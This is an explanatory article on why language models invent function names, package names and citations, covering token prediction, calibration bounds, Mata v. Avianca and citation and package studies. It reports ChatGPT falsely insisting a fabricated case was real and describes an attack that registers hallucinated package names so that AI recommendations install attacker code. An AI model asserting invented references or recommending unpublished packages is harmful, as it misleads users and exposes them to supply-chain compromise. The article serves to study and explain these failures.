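# Why language models invent functions, interfaces and sources that do not exist

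## How a language model writes a name

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. People use these models to answer questions, write software and look up literature. Sometimes the answer names something that does not exist, such as a function that no file contains or an article that nobody wrote. Hallucination is the usual word for false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact. An invented reference is one kind of hallucination, a specific name for something that does not exist.

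Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation", a psychiatric term for filling gaps in memory, which does not suggest that a model has senses. Later papers have given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for wrong answers that change with the random seed, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it only for wrong answers that persist whatever anyone changes while running the model.

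Suppose a programmer asks an assistant what the retry function in `payments.py` does. The programmer attached the file, but the upload failed without an error message, so the model receives only the question. It answers that the function is `retry_with_backoff()`, which repeats a failed payment request up to three times and doubles the wait after each attempt. Plenty of real payment software works like this, but the programmer's file contains only `charge_again()`, which retries once and then stops.

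Nothing in the model malfunctioned. The arithmetic that produced `retry_with_backoff()` also produces correct names.

### Tokens, probabilities and softmax

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows that English tokens mostly match whole words, while the German *Energieinhalt* takes three tokens. Names in code are also split. `retry_with_backoff` might be split into `retry`, `_with`, `_back` and `off`, though the split differs between models. Because a model can combine these pieces freely, it can write a name that never occurred in its training text.

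Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text then follows by multiplication:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". A user's question occupies the first positions in this chain, and each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one, a process called next-token prediction.

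The probabilities start out as scores, known as logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function, which *Stolen Probability* (2020) gives in full, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i | context) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with four words. After "So long and thanks for", the word *all* has a score of 1.2, *the* 0.9, *your* 0.1 and *that* −0.5, and softmax turns these into 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program that runs the model then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling).

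*Express Your Doubts* (2025) describes a language model as a distribution over strings and warns against treating its token probabilities as a model of the world. A probability of 0.9 for `_back` after `retry_with` is an estimate of how the text continues, and it would be the same whether or not the programmer's disk contained a function whose name begins that way.

### No entry for "nothing"

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting ten from every score in the textbook example leaves the probabilities at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. The probabilities therefore don't show whether every candidate is a poor fit. Doubt can still appear as a flat distribution, in which many tokens have similarly low probabilities, but the program has to pick a token from a flat distribution just as it does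 from a peaked one.

*A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) defines the output distribution over the vocabulary plus an end-of-sequence token, so stopping has its own probability. But an empty reply to a question is rare in the text from which models learn. No token is reserved for abstention, meaning a reply that the thing is unknown, missing or nonexistent. The model has to generate a reply such as "I don't see that file" token by token, in competition with replies that begin "The function".

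Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, tried giving abstention a place in the vocabulary. They added a special "I don't know" token to existing models and continued training on ordinary text. Standard training sets the whole target on the token that actually comes next. Whenever the model's top choice was wrong, Cohen and colleagues moved part of that target to the new token:

share moved = ½ × (1 − P(correct token) / P(top token))

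If the correct token had probability 0.1 and the most probable token 0.5, the new token received 0.4 of the target probability. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the method raised the precision of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, meaning the share of its given answers that were correct, from 35.5 to 78.1 percent. However, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 35.5 to 20.5 percent. On another set, TriviaQA, precision rose from 52.0 to 72.5 percent with no loss of correct answers. The method failed with the two smallest models in the study, which stopped giving most of the correct answers they had given before.

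The position of a dedicated token in the sequence matters. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compared placements. Placing the token at the start of the reply forces the model to make an irreversible decision before there is any answer to judge. Placing it at the end worked better overall, and the token's probability then stays near zero until the answer is almost complete. By that point, however, the reply already contains the name, so the token can only flag it.

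### Building the name

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that after the question about `payments.py`, the reply opens with the token `The` with probability 0.60 and `I` with probability 0.15, and other openings, such as `It` and `This`, share the rest. `The` is more likely than `I` because training text contains so many questions followed by answers, which, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, makes answers high-probability continuations of questions.

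An abstention could begin with `I`, which has a probability of 0.15. If `don't` follows with probability 0.5 and then `see` with 0.8, the probability of `I don't see` is 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.06. Other wordings of the same admission might bring the total to 0.10. In a model whose later training included many examples of missing attachments, the same mechanism might give a total of 0.90, a far better outcome.

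In the example, the program draws `The`, and the reply continues as "The retry function in `payments.py` is". The next words could still be an abstention, such as "not in the text you sent". But once the reply starts a code name, almost nothing except a name fits.

| Name so far | Next token | Probability given the text so far (illustrative) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | `retry` | 0.85 | 0.85 |
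| `retry` | `_with` | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| `retry_with` | `_back` | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| `retry_with_back` | `off` | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| `retry_with_backoff` | `()` | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Every token in the table is the most probable one at its step. The only step with much uncertainty is the one after `retry`, where `_payment` might have a probability of 0.30 and `_request` 0.12. The remaining tokens are nearly certain. The final 0.27 is the probability of this exact string, and most of the other 0.73 goes to `retry_payment()`, `retry_request()` and similar names, which are also wrong. The true name, `charge_again()`, would need the token `charge` at the first step, but the user wrote "retry" and nothing in the question favours `charge`.

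Changing the way the program picks tokens does not help. Before softmax, the program divides all the scores by a constant called the temperature, and values below one sharpen the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of `_with` would rise from 0.40 to about 0.60, and greedy decoding would pick it every time. A programmer who asks five times and gets `retry_with_backoff()` each time has therefore learned that the model's distribution favors that name, but has no evidence that the function is in the file. Repeating a question is more informative when the distribution is flat, because the answers vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, with the instruction to give a date only if it knew it. The answers were "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong.

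The probabilities come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log P(next token), using the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network to reduce it. Names like `retry_with_backoff` often appear near words like "payment" and "request" in code, so predicting them there tends to lower the penalty. The formula has no term for whether a particular `payments.py` contains such a function. Jurafsky and Martin point out that pretraining rewards predictable and coherent text but has no way to enforce that the text is true.

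### Each detail becomes input for the next

After the name, the reply lists two arguments, `max_attempts=3` and `base_delay=1.0`, and a return value (the response from the payment provider), then adds that the function arrived in version 2.3. Each of these details is a good prediction from the preceding text. For example, a function with "backoff" in its name needs a delay, and that delay needs a default value. The context now contains the string `retry_with_backoff()` in the same form as if it had come from the file, and no label on the tokens records that the model generated them. As the reply adds details, later tokens have to be consistent with more of them.

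In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 671 billion parameters, how to load environment variables with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a nonexistent package supposedly on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install shared code. The model produced an install command, a usage example, a TypeScript version, and options for the file path, encoding and debug mode. It also gave the sound advice never to commit `.env` files to version control. Here the model copied the false name from the experimenters' question and generated the rest of the answer itself.

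Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that committing to an answer early in a reply can lead a model to state falsehoods that it rejects elsewhere. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, on prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, all too hard to settle in a single prediction step. GPT-4 and ChatGPT opened with yes or no more than 95 percent of the time. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" and then justified it with 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). The wrong "No" was already in the context, and a factorisation normally follows such an answer. When shown their own false claims in fresh sessions, GPT-4 identified 87 percent of them as false and ChatGPT 67 percent, so a gap in knowledge cannot explain those errors.

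That experiment used questions designed to make a model answer too soon. Prompting the models to reason step by step before answering removed many of the errors, but not the mechanism behind them. In about 95 percent of the cases where GPT-4 still went wrong, a mistake in its reasoning led to further false claims. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

More recently, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long, free-running answers from the open Qwen3 models and tracked the probabilities token by token. At the first unsupported claim, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, jumps and then falls by half within a single token. Its disagreement with a stronger reference model takes three to five tokens to fall by half. This fits the table above, where the probability is widely spread at `_with` but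 almost all on one token two tokens later, though the name still has no basis. A detector that relies only on high entropy therefore has very few tokens in which to catch the error.

Chakrabarti also found that an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the model with 8 billion parameters. The factor rose partly because the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the larger one. Hard topics could also produce runs of errors, so Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed both kinds of claim, then intervened directly. Where the two models diverged sharply, the intervention shifted probability away from tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, while holding the average disagreement fixed. Unsupported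 claims in the rest of the reply fell by 35 to 74 percent across six models. This is decent evidence that early errors cause later ones, but the intervention is less useful as a remedy because it requires running the stronger model alongside.

### Copying, recall and composing

A model can also arrive at `retry_with_backoff()` by copying or recall. If the upload had worked and the file contained a function of that name, the model would copy the name from its input. If the question had concerned a famous open-source project whose `payments.py` appeared many times in the training text, the model could recall the name from its weights, the numbers that training has set, without a file in the input. In the programmer's case, the model has neither a supplied file nor a stored one, and it composes a name from familiar parts.

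All three produce the same eighteen characters. The tone of the surrounding sentence doesn't distinguish them either, because the model writes that sentence by the same kind of prediction in each case. They differ in the input and inside the network, where researchers have traced separate circuits for copying and for recall.

Changing the source distinguishes the cases. Suppose the programmer renames the function in the file to `charge_again()` and asks the model again. If the model was copying, its answer changes too. The name in the answer was grounded, meaning that it was there because of the source and a different source would have led to a different name. If the file never reached the model, changing the file doesn't affect the answer, and the name provably carries no information about the file. Recall is an intermediate case, because a recalled name is grounded in something from the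 model's training data, which may be a stranger's `payments.py` rather than the programmer's own.

A composed name can also be right by luck. `retry_with_backoff` is a common name, so some programmers who ask this question without attaching a file will have a function with exactly that name in their code. In those cases the name is not an invented reference, because the function exists. It is still ungrounded, and the match is no reason to put more trust in the arguments and version number that come with it.

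Recall and composing are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected package names that eight models had imported in Python programs but that are not listed on PyPI, the Python package registry. They searched for these names in large collections of training text and found 28 of OLMo's 73 (38 percent) and 21 of Llama-3-70B's 29 (72 percent). They also examined a handful of names from each model. Some were local imports, which are names that a single project gives to its own files, and others belonged to abandoned packages or to a class inside another package. In such cases the model may have stored a real name and then used it for a PyPI package that does not exist.

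For these percentages, the researchers searched actual training data only for OLMo; for the Llama and GPT models, they searched public web collections as stand-ins. An ordinary word such as `container`, which is on their list, would turn up in almost any collection that size, so a match does not show where the model got it. Another name on the list, `rest_framework`, is what programmers write to import a package that PyPI lists as `djangorestframework`. The study gives good reason to doubt that models compose every such name from scratch, but it cannot show how many names they recall and then use in the wrong place.

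### Invention and ordinary error

Models also make mistakes about things that exist, which is different from referring to things that don't. If the file had loaded, the model might have said that `charge_again()` makes two more attempts when it makes only one. That would be an error about a real function, and rereading the code would correct it.

Dasu and colleagues' practical test for code is whether a perfect debugger could fix it without changing what it is grounded in. A quicksort routine with a wrong boundary passes, because quicksort is a real algorithm and the repair is a small change to one condition. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` fails, because that module does not exist and a programmer has to replace it with something else. A borderline case is a real function that is wrong for the purpose. Dasu and colleagues count this as an error if the function could meet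 the request on some reading, but as a hallucination if the model credits it with behaviour it does not have.

Other researchers define hallucination differently, which makes published rates hard to compare. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, define code hallucination by its reliance on fabricated, nonexistent or unsupported elements, yet their categories also include a program that sorts correctly by a method other than the one requested. They acknowledge that hallucinations and ordinary mistakes are hard to tell apart, since both may appear as wrong output. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, define a hallucination as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed, which is closer to the idea of a missing referent.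 On benchmarks that require software libraries, they found nonexistent library features in 8.1 to 40 percent of responses, depending on the model and the benchmark. But they counted these by the type of error message that Python returns, and one of the four types they included is `TypeError`. Python also raises that error when a program passes text to a real function that requires a number, so their count may include ordinary mistakes.

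## 2022 and 2023: invented citations and libraries come to notice

Invented references became a public issue in November 2022 with Galactica, Meta's language model for science. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83 percent of them from 48 million scientific papers. They put special markers around each citation in the training text so that researchers could give the model a passage and have it predict what to cite there. Larger versions predicted citations better, and the team used the model to recommend missing citations for its own paper.

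Almost nothing but a title fits after the opening marker, just as little but the rest of the name fits after the start of a code name in the `payments.py` example. Taylor and colleagues warned that a model may hallucinate, which they described as blending pieces of information stored in its weights.

Meta put a demo of Galactica online and took it down three days later, on November 17, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported at the time that academics had found it crediting real authors with papers that do not exist. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, and many more people soon encountered the same behaviour.

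### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known early case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart injured his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for counterarguments, assuming it was "like a super search engine".

In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) set out what Schwartz typed into ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked for an argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and the response cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for "more cases", and ChatGPT supplied them. Six of the decisions that he and a colleague submitted to the court did not exist.

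One of the six was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two of the three judges named on it sit on that court, but the third sits on the Fifth Circuit. The docket number belongs to a case against the US Attorney General, and the page reference leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another court. The text starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because of overbooking. It also cites other decisions, including four that do not exist and two that have the names of real cases but the wrong court and page.

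Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It said the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases. In June 2023 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the filings, mainly because they had stood by the cases after Avianca and the court could not find them.

### One citation, field by field

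Citations are useful to study because anyone can check their separate parts. Eysenbach (2023) published an unedited interview with ChatGPT in *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*. Eysenbach, who founded the company that publishes the journal *JMIR Medical Education*, asked ChatGPT to pick a highly cited article from that journal and summarise it. The article ChatGPT described does not exist.

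| Field | ChatGPT's answer | What is right or wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | *JMIR Medical Education* | Real, but Eysenbach's question supplied the name |
| Title | "Mobile Apps for Medical Education: A Review of Digital Medical Education Resources" | Suits the journal, but belongs to no article |
| Authors | Six full names | Plausible, but they did not write such an article |
| Year | 2019 | Plausible |
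| DOI | 10.2196/12998 | The publisher's real prefix, followed by a wrong number |

A DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to one publication, is the hardest of these fields to guess. The journal's name and the request for a well-cited article make some title words much more likely than others, and a title built from those words will look right. But the digits of a DOI don't describe the article, so a model that has not stored them has about a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the last five, and about a one-in-100,000 chance of getting all five right. When Eysenbach objected that the DOI was wrong, ChatGPT apologised and gave another, 10.2196/13020, which was also wrong.

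Three of the six authors have the surname Patel, and two have the first name Kunal. The repetition may have come from predicting each name from the names before it, though real author lists repeat names too.

Eysenbach also asked for a critique of the methods. ChatGPT criticised the use of a convenience sample of medical students at one university, which makes no sense for a review of apps. When Eysenbach pointed this out, it criticised the review's search strategy instead. ChatGPT could not have drawn either criticism from the article, but both are common for the type of study they describe.

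An invented citation can include a real identifier that belongs to another article. *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing* describes a GPT-4 citation with a fitting title, a real journal and three authors who do work in the field. The cited article does not exist, but its DOI leads to a different one on the same subject, fertility preservation. Random digits would be very unlikely to match an article on the same subject, so the model had probably reproduced a real DOI from its training data and attached it to a title it generated.

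### The first counts

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, list six earlier studies, mostly in medicine, which together checked 732 citations and found 51 percent fabricated. The share ranged from 17 percent in one medical study to 94 percent in a geography study that checked only 18 citations.

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews on topics such as Brexit and the purpose of Stonehenge. They asked for at least five scholarly sources in each review, then searched library catalogues, databases and publishers' sites for all 636 cited works. They counted a work as real if its title and authors both matched or nearly matched those of an existing work, so they treated a real article cited with the wrong journal as an error, not a fabrication.

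By this fairly lenient rule, 55 percent of GPT-3.5's citations and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. GPT-4 cited more works per review, so its average review still contained almost two invented works, compared with about three for GPT-3.5. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the fabrication rate fell from 73 to 18 percent for journal articles and from 23 to 8 percent for books. It was 70 percent for book chapters with both models, though there were only 33 chapters in total.

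Among the fabricated articles, 98 percent named a real journal. This would make sense if models recall the journal and compose the title, since there are far fewer journals than articles and each journal's name appears many times in training text. Citations to real works had the same weakness as Eysenbach's example. GPT-3.5 gave wrong volume, issue or page numbers for 34 percent of the real articles and chapters, but wrong author names for only 14 percent of the real works.

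Language models recall real citations through ordinary word prediction, without a separate step for recognising and copying them. Walters and Wilder suggested that the software does try to recognise citations and copy them exactly, because they would expect word prediction alone to get every citation wrong. Standard books probably recur more often in training text than single articles, which would explain why the models invented fewer books.

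### Packages that nobody had published

In June 2023 the same behaviour turned up in software, where acting on a false name can do immediate damage. Lanyado (2023), in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?*, used GPT-3.5's programming interface to ask it popular "how to" questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. After each answer he asked for more packages that would do the job, then checked whether every recommended package existed.

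The answers to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, named at least one unpublished package, as did the answers to more than 80 of 227 questions about Python. In total, Lanyado collected over 50 names missing from npm and over 100 missing from Python's registry. His March 2024 follow-up, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, described the test as 457 questions with a rate of almost 30 percent. The first post's figures total 428 questions and give a similar rate of at least 28 percent. Lanyado was trying to find false names and kept asking for more packages, so an ordinary programmer might meet fewer.

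He also showed how an attacker could exploit them. When asked how to connect Node.js to the ArangoDB database, ChatGPT recommended installing `arangodb`, which was not on npm. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name. When a simulated victim asked a similar question, ChatGPT recommended `arangodb` again, and installing it ran Lanyado's code, which sent him the name of the victim's computer. The recommendation was as ungrounded as before, but a check that the package existed would now have passed.

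Lanyado suspected that outdated training data was the cause. Some of the packages might once have existed, and others might be names of GitHub repositories that were never published as packages. His test could not distinguish these cases from names the model had made up, and he demonstrated the attack with only one package. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues later studied the problem systematically in *Package Hallucinations* (2025).

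### Asking whether a paper exists, and asking who wrote it

Schwartz had asked ChatGPT directly whether a case was real and got a false answer. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether asking the same model other questions would expose an invented reference, without searching outside sources.

One study drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each of six models for the titles of five existing references per topic, or 1,000 titles per model. A title counted as invented if a Bing search for it in quotation marks returned nothing. Four computer scientists each checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's judgments matched the Bing results on at least 99.

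GPT-4 invented 46.8 percent of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6 percent and GPT-3 73.6 percent. Meta's open Llama 2 models invented 68.3 percent with 7 billion parameters, 76.7 percent with 13 billion and 66.2 percent with 70 billion. GPT-4's rate is more than twice what Walters and Wilder found. Walters and Wilder had asked about broad first-year essay topics and Agrawal and colleagues about narrow technical ones, so neither number is a general rate at which GPT-4 invents references.

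Many invented titles were mixtures of real ones. For example, the invented title "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" may combine two real titles, one that ends in "for Grid Computing" and another, "Access Control in Cloud Computing".

Each model then answered two kinds of question about its own titles:

- **Direct questions** asked whether the reference exists. One version asked outright, another mentioned that a language model had produced the reference, and a third added other references for comparison. The researchers sampled ten answers to each version, and the score was the share that said yes.
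- **Indirect questions** asked who the authors were, in three separate sessions. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and estimated how far the names overlapped, from 0 to 100 percent. The score was the average overlap.

The sessions have to be separate because in a single conversation the first list of authors would become part of the input, and the model could copy it.

The paper's worked example uses the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". One answer named Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein as its authors, and another named three other people, Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai.

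Answers about an invented paper disagree because the model has no stored author list to reproduce. If pᵢ is the probability of giving author list i, the chance that two independent answers match exactly is:

P(match) = Σᵢ pᵢ²

Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives the correct author list for a well-known paper with probability 0.95. Two answers then match about 90 percent of the time. For an invented paper, the probability is spread over many plausible author lists. If twenty lists are equally likely, two answers match only 5 percent of the time. A yes/no question has only two possible answers, and the model can answer "yes" every time if the title is plausible.

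Agrawal and colleagues measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random real title scores higher than a random invented one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. With GPT-4, the plainest direct question worked just as well as the indirect questions when the researchers averaged ten answers (0.887 against 0.878). With ChatGPT and the largest Llama model, the indirect questions did better than any direct version. Combining both kinds worked best for every model, but none of the methods worked well with GPT-3 or the two smaller Llamas.

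The paper's appendix lists random samples of GPT-4's titles with their indirect scores. Of 30 titles that Bing marked as invented, 26 scored zero. One of those 26 may be real, since a manual search found a work of the same name. Of 30 real titles, 19 scored a perfect 1 and two scored zero. A real paper fails the test if the model can produce its title but has not stored its authors' names.

The opposite failure, in which the answers agree about a book that does not exist, matters more. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three answers named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers agreed because one list of authors was by far the most likely. As with the repeated answer `retry_with_backoff()`, agreement is weak evidence that a book or function exists.

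Agrawal and colleagues concluded that hallucination is not entirely a problem of training, since the same model that invents a reference can often help detect it. The AUC figures support this for the larger models. But the method asks the model about authors only after it has written the title, and ordinary generation has no step that compares several author lists before giving a reference. The researchers called their method only partially reliable and too expensive to be practical.

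### The expected cures

Many people at the time expected larger models to fix the problem. GPT-4's results encouraged this, although in Llama 2 ten times as many parameters lowered the rate by only two percentage points. People also hoped that search would help. Taylor and colleagues had built Galactica to work from its weights alone but saw a strong case for adding retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to read. The Decoder's *Danger to science* quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus during the Galactica dispute as saying that a "decent AI system" could check such information online, and Eysenbach called live access to the literature a prerequisite for summarising research. Larger models and search have not eliminated invented references, and *AI misuse of retracted literature* still found them in 2025 in answers from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok 3.

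## From 2023: the statistical argument that training leads to invention

By late 2023, most explanations of invented references involved some defect, such as false or outdated training data, or a network that outputs a word before computing the rest of the sentence. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a good predictor would make things up even without these defects. In their idealised setting, the training text contains no errors, the world does not change, and nobody asks the model any questions, so it cannot be misled by one.

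*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* begins with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes such sentences unprompted will nearly always write false ones, because very few of the possible combinations of person, dish, place and day ever happened.

The proof concerns the probabilities of whole statements and does not depend on writing token by token, so a system that produced entire sentences at once would have the same problem. The snowballing of early mistakes is an additional problem.

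### Calibration and facts seen once

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. They sort all possible statements into groups according to how probable the model makes them. The model is calibrated if the average probability in each group matches the frequency of those statements in the source of the training text. Miscalibration measures the gap on a scale from 0 to 1:

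miscalibration = ½ Σ | average true probability in the statement's group − model's probability of the statement |

The sum runs over all statements. Applying the test to statements instead of tokens matters because older models that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated word by word but mostly wrote gibberish.

The second ingredient is the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is missing from the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates it. The estimate is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

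Suppose a fact has probability p of appearing in any one document. It is absent from all n documents with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives its contribution to the expected share seen once, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two contributions are almost equal for a rare fact, and both are close to zero for a common fact in a large sample. Their sums over all facts are therefore close, which is why the share seen once approximates the missing mass.

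### The bound in numbers

The simplest version of the result holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

M is the share of facts seen once, n is the number of training documents, and s measures how rare true statements are, with at least eˢ false statements for each true one. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact. It also assumes regularity, meaning that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another.

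Suppose that 10,000 training documents each state one fact, and that 1,200 of those facts appear in only one document. M is 0.12, so about 12 percent of the probability in the source lies on facts that are not in the training documents. A calibrated model must also put about 12 percent of its probability on statements that are not in those documents. But it cannot distinguish true ones from false ones, and if there are a million false statements for each true one, nearly all of that 12 percent goes to false statements.

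The correction terms lower this figure considerably. At 99 percent confidence (δ = 0.01), the rarity term is only 0.0003, but the sampling term is 0.062. The guaranteed minimum hallucination rate for a perfectly calibrated model is therefore 0.058, or about 6 percent. With a million documents and the same share of facts seen once, the sampling term shrinks to 0.006 and the minimum rises to 11 percent.

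A model that repeated only facts from its training data would never hallucinate, but its miscalibration would be about 0.12, which cancels M in the bound. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate no higher than M, so the bound cannot be made much stronger in general. Their model has no other use, since it picks at random among seen facts and, at a rate of M, among unseen statements.

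Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of records seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The bound allows hallucination to rise only half as much as M here because miscalibration rose too.

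They then deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to some training examples. Repeating as few as 5 percent of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40 percent without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. This supports the claim that there is a trade-off between good calibration and low hallucination. It also counts against removing every duplicate from training data, as developers often try to do. However, the strength of the effect varied between models, so the formula cannot be used to calculate a commercial model's error rate.

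### From writing statements to judging them

The 2023 bound covers unprompted text and works poorly for facts with few possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes the rarity term 300/364, or 0.82, at 99 percent confidence. Subtracting 0.82 from the 12 percent gives a negative number, so the bound sets no minimum for birthdays.

Kalai and Vempala wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with two OpenAI colleagues in September 2025. It adds prompts and abstentions to the earlier argument and explains errors more generally. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. Both papers compare writing a valid statement with an apparently easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

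The judging test draws half its items from valid text and half at random from plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if someone reads off the probability it gives each item and accepts the item when that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

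Here δ instead means the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does, which is a weak form of miscalibration.

The factor of two arises because false statements make up half the test. A false statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| adds more than 1/|E| to the error rate in writing, but only half of 1/|E| to the error rate in judging.

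The other possible mistake is to reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose such statements make up 12 percent of real text. A calibrated model then also places about 12 percent of its output below the threshold. The true statements there have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since none has a probability above 1/|E|, and the rest of the 12 percent goes to errors. In the test, this mistake again has half weight, so it counts as 6 percent. The model will therefore write invalid statements about twice as often as it misjudges validity in the test.

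Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the outputs above the threshold, rescaling the probabilities would reduce the training loss, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to do this.

The judging task is easy for spelling because the rules appear throughout the text. Birthdays follow no rule, so a model that has not seen a particular birthday can only guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one with only pretraining) should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. Removing every falsehood from the data would not help, nor would including many examples of "I don't know".

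The exact theorem again subtracts correction terms. The term for wrong answers falls from 0.82 to 2/364, or about 0.005, but there is a new sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. With N = 10,000 training examples, this term is 0.90, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the worked example. With 100 million examples it is 0.015, and if 12 percent are seen once, the theorem guarantees an error rate of about 10 percent. The "at least 20 percent" in the birthday example therefore applies only to very large datasets and well-calibrated models.

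### Why guessing pays

Developers train a base model further before releasing it, partly to reduce hallucination. The second half of the argument is about why some hallucination remains after this training. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even a one-in-365 chance of getting a birthday right.

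With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, the expected score of a guess becomes:

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining still earns zero, so guessing pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

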